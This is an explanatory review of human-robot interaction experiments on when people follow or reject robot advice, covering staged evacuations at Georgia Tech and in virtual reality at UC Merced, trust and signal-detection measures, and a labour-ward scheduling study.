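# How people accept or reject robot advice in safety-critical tasks, and what a robot's presence changes

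## What the experiments measure and the ideas they rest on

Human–robot interaction researchers study how people work, talk and share space with robots. They have long been interested in whether people follow a robot's advice when they have to act and the outcome matters. The robot may point towards an exit, ask for an identity card or tell someone which cable to unplug. Experimenters stage these situations, sometimes make the robot's recommendation wrong, and record what people do. In 2016, for example, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology filled a corridor with artificial smoke to see whether people would follow a robot guide that had already lost its way once.

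Some researchers conclude that people follow robots far too readily, while others find that people weigh a robot's advice and often refuse it, much as workers learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for nothing. Researchers also disagree about whether a robot in the room has more influence than the same character on a screen. Part of the trouble is that the same word often refers to an opinion in one experiment and an action in the next. Aroyo and colleagues (2021) complained in *Overtrusting robots* that research on excessive trust in robots lacked conceptual clarity and a shared framework.

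### Compliance and trust

Compliance is the act of doing what a robot requests or recommends when one could refuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach a goal when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

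Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, prefer to define trust as a belief that the other party will act to reduce a risk one has taken. Their definition is useful because it sets conditions that a situation must meet to involve trust. The person must have a safe option whose result does not depend on the robot. The risky option must turn out better than the safe one if the robot does its part, and worse if it does not. The person must also think the robot is likely enough to do its part. They wrote short stories that met or broke these conditions and asked 128 people online whether a character's choice showed trust. Readers agreed with the theory in 93% of responses to the stories that met the conditions and 66% of responses to those that did not.

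On this account, people who see no alternative to following a robot are not trusting it, however closely they follow. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people what they would do if a robot approached them during a fire alarm and told them to come along, and 94% said they would go. The researchers then asked why, avoiding any mention of trust, and one participant answered that "my only option is to follow". Because the fire was imagined, the percentage is little evidence of how people would act in a real one, but the answer gives a reason for following that a simple count of followers would not reveal.

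A trust questionnaire and a count of compliance can give different results. In one series of experiments by Wagner and colleagues, participants steered through a simulated maze and could choose to take a robot guide. They earned about $2, plus a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. When the guide led them badly, they reported less trust in it, but the share choosing the robot in the next maze fell by only 30%. Many took it again because, according to their comments, a poor guide seemed better than none. When the researchers presented the same maze as an emergency, in which the player's character would die unless it found the exit in time, the share fell by 50% after one failure, roughly in line with the trust ratings.

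In a recent chatbot study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the right answer after each one. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they still took its advice 61% of the time.

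Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature on automation and found that the correlation between people's trust ratings and how much they depended on a system was, on average, quite low. Making a system more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The order of measurement also matters, because people who fill in a questionnaire after making a decision may infer their trust from what they have just done. Wagner and colleagues suspected that some of their own participants did this.

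### When following is a mistake

Following a robot is often sensible, so a theory of excessive trust needs a standard for what is excessive. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Wagner and Nayyar, in *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2018), instead tie it to risk, meaning the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes this account as one in which a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that its recommendation is wrong, the harm that would follow if it is, or both. Lee and See's definition does not include harm. Someone can know how often a delivery robot makes mistakes and still overtrust it because they have never considered what a mistake would do on a staircase.

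Undertrust is the opposite error: rejecting a robot's advice although following it would give the better expected outcome.

Wagner and colleagues compare the risk of following with the amount of risk a person will tolerate. For someone choosing between a robot's advice and their own judgement, the natural comparison is with the risk of going their own way. That gives a simple rule. Follow the robot when

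chance the robot is wrong × loss if it is wrong < chance one's own choice is wrong × loss if it is wrong

Suppose a robot in a smoky building points down an unfamiliar corridor, but the person would have gone back the way they came. The robot is wrong one time in ten, and following it to a locked door would add ten minutes in the smoke. The person is wrong three times in ten, but that mistake would add only two minutes. The expected delay is 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute if they follow the robot and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes if they don't. They should refuse the robot's advice, even though it is wrong a third as often as they are.

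A person who thinks the robot is wrong only one time in twenty expects to lose half a minute on average by following it, so they follow. They also follow if they have the error rate right but think the locked door would delay them by only five minutes. In both cases they overtrust the robot. Undertrust can occur if a wrong turn by the robot would really delay them by four minutes, so that following it loses 0.4 minutes on average and is the better choice. A person who believes the robot is wrong two times in ten will expect to lose 0.8 minutes and refuse good advice.

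Under this rule, a person can also go wrong by judging the robot accurately but underrating themselves, a mistake that Wagner and Nayyar's account does not cover. If the person in the original example thinks their own choice is wrong six times in ten, the figure for that choice rises to 1.2 minutes and following the robot looks right. An observer would see the same behaviour as in overtrust, but the person has misjudged their own sense of direction.

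A harder problem is whether to judge trust against the robot's true chance of error or against what participants could reasonably expect. In an experiment where the robot always points the wrong way, its true chance of error is 100%, and everyone who follows has underestimated it. Yet a participant who meets an official-looking guide robot in a university building has good reason to expect it to know the exits. Whether that person was credulous or deceived depends on what they had seen of the robot beforehand, which is why many experimenters have it make a visible mistake first. Holbrook and colleagues stage a shooting in virtual reality, count following the robot's bad advice as overtrust, and include two such mistakes. They also run a version in which the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, to see what people do without advice. Without such a comparison, a count of followers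 includes people who would have gone that way anyway.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

Two people can comply with a robot equally often but differ in how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose each receives ten good recommendations and ten bad ones. Person A accepts nine of the good ones and two of the bad ones, while person B accepts six of the good ones and five of the bad ones. Both have a compliance rate of 55%, but B accepts good advice only slightly more often than bad.

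Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that developed around tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, measures how well a person can tell good advice from bad. It assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Good advice tends to seem sounder than bad advice, but the impressions overlap, so some bad advice seems fine and some good advice seems odd. The score d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad advice make, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely the impressions scatter. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a detector with a d′ of zero cannot tell signal from noise at all.

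The calculation needs only two proportions:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84. For A, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. For B it is 0.25 − 0, or 0.25. These figures are rough because there are so few decisions. The formula also fails for a person who accepts all ten good recommendations, because z of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, adding half a decision to each count and one to each total. This lowers A's score to about 1.8 and barely changes B's.

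The theory separates d′ from the criterion, the point on the scale of impressions above which a person says yes. Lowering the criterion makes someone accept more good and bad advice without making them any better at telling the two apart. Overtrust can come from a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and undertrust from one that is too strict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish the situations in which they should. The distinction also matters for the rule above, because a person whose d′ is near zero cannot pick out the bad advice and can do no better than always or never following, whichever has the smaller expected loss. Following a robot every time is then reasonable if the robot is usually right.

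In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to ten datasets on advice from AI systems, covering more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. When their first judgement differed from the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Neither rate alone shows how well people told good advice from bad. Together they give a d′ of only about 0.4, and they show that people mostly kept their own answer whether the AI was right or wrong.

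Robot experiments seldom allow the calculation. In a staged emergency, each participant makes one decision, and in many of these experiments the robot gives everyone bad advice. Researchers can then measure how often people accept bad advice, but not how often they would accept good advice. If 90% of people follow a robot to the wrong door, they may be unable to tell good guidance from bad, or they may have a low criterion because a siren is sounding. A second group who received good advice would help to decide between these explanations.

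### Two older lines of research

Long before robots were used to guide evacuations, engineers and psychologists in the field of human factors studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who worked with automatic systems. Two of their terms recur in writing about robots. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. Complacency is a failure to keep checking a system because it usually works. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Human factors researchers call the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse, and they have never treated either as the way people normally respond to automation.

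Wagner and colleagues point out that the operators in this work can take back control of a machine, but a person whom a robot offers to lead out of a building can only choose whether to follow it. Operators also have training and usually months of experience with the system, whereas a participant in a robot experiment may have met the robot ten minutes earlier.

The other line of research started from ordinary computers. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers and televisions much as they treat other people, and that very slight social cues are enough to make them do so. Social cues are humanlike signals such as speech, gaze, gesture, facial expression and body shape. In one experiment by Nass and two colleagues, participants ranked items for survival in a desert and exchanged views with a computer before making their final ranking.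 The experimenters told half of them that they and the computer were a team. Those participants rated the quality of the computer's information higher than participants who believed they were working alone did. Another finding was that software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant users, while software that used phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" appealed more to submissive ones.

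People can react socially even to a computer that displays only text. *Sociable Robots* (Kidd, 2003), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from the expectation that a robot with a face and a voice would draw stronger reactions. But the finding can also support the opposite conclusion, since it is not obvious what a physical body adds if screens already prompt people to behave socially.

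### Separating the body from the screen

Embodiment, physical presence and social presence have different meanings here. Embodiment is having a body, whether physical or virtual. Physical presence means the robot's body is in the same room as the person. Social presence is the person's sense of being with another social being. A robot on a video link is embodied but not physically present, and an animated character on a screen can produce social presence without a physical body.

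Kidd ran into the difficulty in his first experiment, which compared reactions to a robot, an animated character and a human. The robot was a real object in front of the participant, while the animated character was a drawing on a screen. Either difference could have caused any difference in people's responses. Kidd therefore used the same robot throughout his second experiment. Half of the participants had it in front of them and half saw it on a television, and both groups knew they were interacting with a real robot. Together, the two experiments suggest a comparison with three conditions.

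| What the participant sees | Body | In the room? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot itself | physical | yes |
| The same robot on live video | physical | no |
| An animated character on a screen | virtual | no |

Comparing the robot in the room with the same robot on video isolates the effect of physical presence, because the body, voice and behaviour stay the same. Comparing the robot on video with the animated character isolates the effect of having a physical rather than a drawn body, because both are on a screen. If an experiment compares only the robot in the room with the animated character, presence and type of body both change, so the results cannot show which one mattered. None of these three comparisons tests the effect of embodiment itself, which would require an adviser with no visible body, such as a voice from a loudspeaker.

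Even the best-controlled comparison, between a robot in the room and the same robot on live video, changes more than the robot's presence. The picture on the screen may be smaller than the robot, and an arm pointing on a screen does not indicate a place in the viewer's room. The video has to be live because a recording cannot react to what the participant does, so an experiment that used one would also be comparing a responsive robot with an unresponsive one.

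Social presence does not appear in the table because experimenters cannot assign it. Participants feel it, and researchers measure it afterwards, usually by questionnaire. Kidd borrowed a scale by Matthew Lombard and Theresa Ditton, who describe presence as an illusion that no medium stands between oneself and the other. A lively character on a screen may well score higher on such a scale than a clumsy robot two metres away. So if people comply more with a robot in the room, it may be because they feel more social presence, or for a simpler reason, such as the robot being large and blocking their way. An experiment that measures social presence in every condition can begin to separate these explanations.

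### The person behind the robot

In many of these experiments, participants believe that the robot is acting on its own, while a hidden researcher steers it, chooses its lines, or both. Roboticists call this deception the "Wizard of Oz" method. Wagner and colleagues used it when they moved their guidance experiments from the computer screen to a real building.

Researchers have good practical reasons to have a hidden operator control the robot. A robot that can hold a conversation or find its way through smoke is hard to build, and making it do so identically for every participant is harder. A hidden operator lets researchers study reactions to a more capable robot than the one they have, and make the robot err at the same moment for each person.

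Using a hidden human operator limits what these experiments can show. People respond to the operator's timing and understanding of speech, so their compliance may not carry over to a robot that has neither. An operator who knows the expected result can also influence it unintentionally, for example by having the robot wait a little longer for a hesitant participant. A participant who guesses that someone is controlling the robot may be complying with that person. The script also determines the robot's reliability. A real robot's errors tend to come with warning signs, such as a stall in a doorway or a misheard word, while a scripted robot can give wrong directions as confidently and fluently as correct ones.

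## The case that people follow robots too readily in emergencies

The researchers who make this case initially worried that people would trust robots too little. Paul Robinette, then a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was working with the roboticist Ayanna Howard and the engineer Alan Wagner on robots that could lead people out of burning buildings. "We thought that there wouldn't be enough trust," Robinette said, as quoted in Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had reported in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that a single failure by the robot in their simulations was enough to cause a significant loss of trust.

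The researchers had another reason to doubt that people would follow a robot. Evacuees tend to leave through the door they came in by, as Wagner notes in his slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, and crowding at one door can be deadly. His example is the Station nightclub fire of 2003, which killed 100 people. Robots could spread a crowd over several exits, but only if people would give up the familiar route when a robot pointed to another.

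After staging a fire, Robinette, Howard and Wagner changed their minds and came to think that people in an emergency trust a robot's directions too much, even when they have seen it go wrong and a safer way out is close by. Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, has since reached a similar view. In the press release *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016), Wagner said the more important question might now be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much".

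### Smoke in the corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) describe the staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. They recruited volunteers at Georgia Tech, most of them students, paid them $10 each and told them nothing about an emergency. Each volunteer met a wheeled robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, with white arms for pointing. The team chose arms after design studies with 368 people in which, according to Wagner's slides, a robot's movement alone was not enough to show people where to go. A hidden researcher controlled the robot.

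The robot first led the volunteer to a meeting room. It took an efficient route for 13 of the 26 people in the main study. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before reaching the right one. The volunteer then shut the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

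When the volunteers opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red lights and pointing its arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in another direction and had exit signs over it. All 26 went where the robot pointed, including the 13 who had followed it into the wrong room a few minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had thought some people would trust the robot, "but we didn't expect 100 percent of people would" (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

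A result of 26 out of 26 does not mean that everyone would follow. If a share *p* of people like these would do so, the chance that 26 in a row follow is *p* multiplied by itself 26 times. That chance drops below 5% when *p* is below about 0.89:

0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.89

So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at least about 89%. For the 13 people who had seen the robot go wrong, the lower limit is about 79%.

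Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people started the main study. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the meeting room. Counting those two as refusals would make the result 26 out of 28, still a large majority, and lower the limit from 89% to about 79%. Leaving them out is defensible, since someone who stays behind a closed door has not turned down the robot's directions.

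The main study is much weaker evidence that the robot's mistakes on the walk made no difference. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment cannot rule out a modest drop. If the mistakes had reduced the true rate of following to 85%, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that all 13 people in that group followed.

### A broken robot and a dark room

The wrong turn had not deterred anyone from following the robot, so the researchers tried to find out what would. They ran three exploratory conditions with 16 more people, bringing the total to 42. In one, with five people, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, also with five people, the researchers immobilised the robot. In the last, with six people, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with a couch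 partly blocking the doorway and no visible exit.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). Gizmodo reported what the six people in the dark-room condition did. Subtracting those six and the main study's participants from the totals shows that nine of the ten people who had the broken or the immobilised robot followed it.

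| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walk to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong room and circling | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken or immobilised robot | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointing to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Most people followed a robot even after a member of staff told them it had broken down, which is about as clear a warning as a person could get. The results for the broken and immobilised robots are the most surprising part of the experiment if people keep track of a machine's record.

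The dark-room result is harder to interpret. Two of the six people squeezed past the couch into the room, two stood next to the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. The researchers stress that most of the six did not use the marked exit, but most did not do what the robot indicated either. With so few people, the true share who would enter the room could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

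The 26 people in the main study may not have made a mistake. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and, as Gizmodo observed, they might have assumed that its makers had programmed it to choose the best way out, perhaps to avoid a fire near the front door. Following it would be reasonable on that assumption. The robot's wrong turn on the way to the meeting room would weaken the assumption, but a robot that is bad at finding a particular room can still have accurate information about the exits.

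The volunteers may also have felt little danger. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, although their reports of confusion changed noticeably. Someone who suspects a drill loses nothing by leaving through the back exit. The researchers had also asked everyone to follow the robot just minutes earlier, which may have suggested that they should follow it again. The study had no comparison group that met the smoke without a robot in the corridor, so it is unknown how many people would have used the back exit anyway. Probably few would have, because people strongly prefer to leave the way they came in.

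### Fire and gunfire in virtual reality

Researchers can put people in only limited danger in a real building, so Holbrook's laboratory uses virtual reality, where a robot can lead someone towards visible flames or an armed attacker. Holbrook had already warned about overtrust after an experiment on simulated life-or-death decisions, in which about two-thirds of people let a robot's random advice change their minds (UC Merced, 2024, *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*).

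The university's researchers have now published a much larger evacuation study in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants followed the robot into danger. Hong (2026), in the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, puts the figure at 59% and writes that about 300 university students took part.

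The students put on headsets and saw a virtual copy of the real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on the desk. A robot then guided them through a building, went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. Next, they faced either a simulated fire or a simulated shooting. In the fire, they smelled smoke from a device worn around the neck and felt warm air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard the researchers' own recordings of screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and asked the students to follow it. 59% did, walking past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

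Holbrook and colleagues described an earlier version of the method in 2023. It had a shooting but no fire, and the researchers planned to add full-body suits that would use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. The robot gave a series of bad recommendations. It first told people to hide when they could have escaped, and finally led them towards a distant exit near the attacker, although they had just seen other characters flee through nearby exits.

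Following the robot is much harder to defend here than in the smoky corridor, where a student at Georgia Tech could believe that the back exit was safer. A student who walks towards gunfire, past an exit or a hiding place, would need to be very sure that the robot had information they lacked, and they had just heard it say it had got lost twice.

The study also included a comparison group, which the 2016 experiment lacked. For some students, the robot switched itself off when the emergency began, and all of them escaped or hid at once. If this group had about 100 people, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of people would walk into danger without the robot's advice. So nearly all of the 59% went that way because the robot asked them to, not because they were lost or had misunderstood where the danger was.

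Hong also sees this group as a sign that students took the emergency seriously. That is less certain, because a player who felt no fear would also run from a virtual gunman to win. The group does show that students could recognise a safe option and use it when nobody was guiding them.

A step in the 2023 procedure addresses another doubt about the Georgia Tech result, that people may not have realised they were free to leave the robot. Before the shooting, each participant toured a peaceful building. The robot reminded them that they could go anywhere and pick up any object, then followed them for two minutes while they explored. It then asked them to lead the way out through any exit they liked, and explained that any visible exit would always take them to the next stage. Participants therefore knew that the doors worked and that the simulation did not punish them for wandering off, so anyone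 who followed the robot past a similar door a few minutes later had little reason to think there was no alternative.

The practice does not remove all pressure to follow the robot. In the same procedure, the robot explained the study, had participants practise walking, gave them permission to wander, sent them to the lift and directed them to the questionnaires. They spent the whole session doing what it asked, much as they would with a human experimenter.

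The study also did not compare the robot with a human guide or a voice from a loudspeaker. If 59% of students would follow any confident instruction in a crisis, then they follow instructions too readily in general and have no special weakness for robots. That would still matter to anyone planning to put robots in buildings.

Students followed a humanoid robot into danger 69% of the time and a less humanlike one 49% of the time. The two groups were probably about the same size, because the overall figure of 59% is exactly halfway between these rates. With 100 people in each, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 7 to 33 points. A humanlike body therefore seems to make people more likely to follow, though how much more is uncertain. But about half the students also followed the less humanlike robot, so the humanlike shape cannot be the main reason for following.

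The Georgia Tech robot was pointing to a real exit, while the Merced robot was leading people into danger, so the difference between 26 out of 26 in a real corridor and 59% in a headset doesn't show that people follow more readily in real life. It is fairer to compare the Merced result with the dark room, where two out of six went in, but six people are too few to reveal a difference. Wagner has argued that simulations of emergencies need support from experiments with real robots in real buildings. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021), he warns that designers who rely on results from artificial settings could put evacuees at greater risk.

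### Why people might follow a faulty guide

Wagner's first explanation is that people overestimate what robots know. In the Georgia Tech Research Institute's release, he added that they also seem to think robots never make mistakes. Most of the volunteers explained afterwards that they felt the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. This is overtrust in the sense of underestimating the chance of error. It fits the main Georgia Tech result well, but the Merced result less well, because there the robot had admitted its errors and the danger ahead was obvious.

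The Georgia Tech researchers also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people were more inclined to trust under time pressure. Wagner's review adds that people who use robots in classrooms or at home are usually relaxed and can think about how well the machine is doing. People in an evacuation tend to be tense, confused and easily influenced, and they react to the robot without considering its performance. On this account, the volunteers who had seen the robot go into the wrong room did not take that mistake into account when the alarm went off, even though they had neither forgotten nor forgiven it.

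Disasters in which official guidance was wrong support the idea. Wagner mentions that loudspeaker announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to go back to their desks. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side has some of the same official standing.

*The Development of Overtrust*, a study by researchers outside the group, offers a related explanation of the Georgia Tech result. People in danger may be glad to hand over responsibility for the decision, just as bystanders are slower to act when others are present. They would then trust a faulty robot more as the danger increased, even though that is when they have the most reason to be careful.

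Stress may also narrow what people notice. According to Wagner's slides, few of the Georgia Tech volunteers noticed the exit sign, and they were focused on the robot, which was brightly lit and right in front of them. The Merced researchers likewise say that extreme stress narrows a person's field of view and the range of things they consider. Their virtual reality system tracks where people look, so it can be used to test this. Narrowed attention would be a good explanation if people who follow the robot have hardly glanced at the exits, but not if they looked straight at an exit and walked past it.

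If this explanation is right, "overtrust" may be the wrong word. Wagner and colleagues admit that when people follow a robot because they see no alternative, an observer can easily mistake this for trust. The Georgia Tech volunteers knew about the front door because they had come in through it, but they may not have thought of it while an alarm was ringing. If they didn't, designers should focus on making exits more conspicuous, because lowering people's opinion of robots would change little.

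The last explanation is that frightened people want company. According to Hong, the Merced researchers think that danger strengthens an instinct to band together with others and rely on them, which can mislead a person who regards a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Two of their results fit this explanation. Students who felt more warmly towards robots were more likely to follow one into danger, and the humanoid attracted more followers. A wish not to be alone could also explain why the two volunteers at Georgia Tech stood beside the robot in the smoke, neither obeying it nor leaving. This evidence is not decisive. People may like a robot because they think it is competent, and a humanlike body may make it seem more intelligent as well as better company. Under the 2023 procedure, participants rated how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed, so the researchers can check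 which rating best predicts following.

If people follow a robot partly for company, they should follow it less when there are other people to go with. At Georgia Tech, each volunteer faced the smoke alone with the robot, and all 26 followed it. According to Wagner's review, only one other team had tested a physical robot in an evacuation experiment with human participants by 2021. That team's robot guided a crowd and shortened evacuation times, but only about 12% of the evacuees followed its guidance. Since the robot was helping, this looks more like too little trust than too much. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the crowd may not explain the lower figure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that nearly everyone will follow a robot guide wherever it is used.

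In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty, Wagner and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot's directions differed from the way a group of animated people was moving. Participants were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained itself. This is useful if the robot is right and the crowd is heading for a blocked door, but a plausible explanation from a robot that is wrong could draw people away from a crowd that is going the right way.

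The group's advice to designers faces the same difficulty. Wagner's review suggests that an evacuation robot may need a commanding presence because many people do not leave when an alarm sounds. After the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But a more commanding robot will also lead more people the wrong way when it makes a mistake. Robinette's answer, in R&D World, is that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". The Merced robot did this in part by admitting both of its wrong turns, but it then asked people to follow it without warning them that it might be wrong again, and most did. To give such a warning in time, a robot would have to recognise its mistake while making it, and a robot that could do that could often correct its course instead.

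## The case that people judge robot advice and often refuse it

Robinette's team expected people to trust robots too little but came to think they trusted them too much. Matthew Gombolay, Julie Shah and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wanted a robot to help run a labour ward, feared from the start that staff would do whatever it suggested. In their experiment, however, nurses and doctors accepted about nine in ten of the robot's good suggestions and rejected almost nine in ten of its bad ones.

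That is the best evidence that people can tell good robot advice from bad. Other researchers have found people resisting robots for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, particularly when the robot acts as if it were in charge. In older research on alarms and forecasting programs, people also turned down warnings and predictions they would have done better to accept.

### An adviser on the labour ward

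A resource nurse on a labour ward assigns each patient a nurse and a room. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the resource nurse coordinates 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms at once, according to MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*.

In *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016), Gombolay, Yang and colleagues tested 17 nurses and doctors in this role. Their 2018 paper, *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, raised the number to 24. The participants ran a simulated ward, originally built as a training tool, for four ten-minute rounds. Every so often an adviser recommended an assignment, and the participant clicked a button to accept or reject it.

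A Nao, a small humanoid robot that gestured as it spoke, gave the advice in two rounds, and the computer gave it in the other two. Both used the same synthetic voice and showed the same text on the screen. Each gave good advice in one round and bad advice in the other, and participants did not know which to expect.

Experts find it hard to explain how they make such decisions, so the researchers had a program learn to give good advice from examples rather than programming the rules themselves. Seven resource nurses who did not take part in the experiment played the simulation for two and a half hours and made more than 3,000 decisions. The program compared each assignment they made with the alternatives available at that moment, using details such as whether a bed was free and how many patients a nurse already had. It learned from these comparisons to predict which of two assignments an experienced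 nurse would prefer.

The adviser gave good advice by recommending the assignment that won the most comparisons, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who had none, and bad advice by recommending the one that won the fewest. Some of the bad suggestions were impossible, like moving a patient into an occupied room. Others were possible but unwise, like sending someone who had just had an operation to triage, where staff assess new arrivals.

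| Adviser | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Average trust rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 4.22 |
| Computer | 27 of 203 (13.3%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) | 4.16 |

Neither difference in error rates is statistically significant. For both advisers, the pooled decisions give a d′ of about 2.4, far above the 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' datasets on AI advice. But the nurses and doctors had an easier task, because the bad advice they received was close to the worst available, and because Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI had already disagreed.

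Participants reported more trust after good advice (an average rating of 5.17) than after bad advice (3.22). They found the robot more sociable than the computer and more like a possible friend, but they did not trust it more or accept more of its bad suggestions. So liking a robot does not necessarily lead people to follow it, at least when they are calm and know the work.

The quality of the advice changed halfway through, and participants adjusted quickly. After two rounds of bad advice, participants rejected 16 of 106 good suggestions (15%) in the third round but only 7 of 100 in the fourth. Participants who had good advice from the start rejected 15 of 97 in their first round, so two rounds of bad advice left people about as wary as newcomers. Those who went from good advice to bad adjusted similarly, accepting 16 of 100 bad suggestions in the third round and 8 of 107 in the fourth.

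Gombolay and colleagues argue that the robot's body helped people cope with the change, because errors rose significantly with the computer but not with the robot. The counts only weakly support this. In the third round, participants accepted 9 of 51 bad suggestions from the computer and 7 of 49 from the robot, and rejected 9 of 50 good suggestions from the computer and 7 of 56 from the robot. Each comparison differs by only two errors, which could easily be chance.

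The team later took the robot to a real labour ward for three hours, where three staff members asked it ten questions. Background noise spoiled three exchanges. The visit showed that the system could work on a ward, but it was too short to show whether busy staff would catch the robot's mistakes.

### Why nurses might check what evacuees accept

The researchers' own explanation is that experts are harder to sway. A resource nurse knows that a room with a patient in it is not free, and usually has an assignment in mind before the robot speaks. The volunteers who followed a robot through smoke at Georgia Tech could not see whether either exit was safe. Good and bad directions would have looked much the same to them, so their d′ would have been low however carefully they thought.

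This explanation is plausible but untested, because Gombolay and colleagues did not include a group of beginners. Their ward also differed from a fire in ways unrelated to expertise. Nobody was in danger, and the researchers asked participants to use their own judgement. They also gave participants a button for rejecting the advice, which did not work until the adviser had finished speaking. People in a fire get neither that pause nor a reminder that they can refuse.

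The amount of bad advice probably mattered too. Each participant received about 35 suggestions, half of them bad, and soon had reason to check every one. A hospital would not keep a robot that was wrong half the time, and staff would have much less reason to stay alert with one that was wrong once a month. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were also professionals, and they did not notice that their navigation system had failed.

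Advice counted as "good" if it matched what other resource nurses would have done, so the 90% acceptance rate partly reflects agreement among nurses. Obstetricians and labour-ward staff reviewed what the program had learned, but the researchers did not measure whether accepting a suggestion left the simulated patients better off. A harder test would use a robot that had found a better plan that no nurse would think of. Nurses who reject advice because it differs from their own plan would do badly on that test, even though they would do well in this experiment.

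### Robots that give orders

Wagner and his colleagues suggested that the robot in the smoke had become an authority figure. In a calmer setting, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found that authority made a robot less persuasive. They distinguished formal authority, which comes from a person's position, from real authority, which comes from control over rewards and penalties (University of Toronto Engineering, *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*).

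For some participants, the robot ran the experiment and they dealt with no one else. For others, a human researcher ran it and introduced the robot as a helper. Everyone did a set of tasks twice, once with the robot offering money for correct answers and once with it taking money away for wrong ones. The robot was generally less persuasive when it was in charge than when it was a helper.

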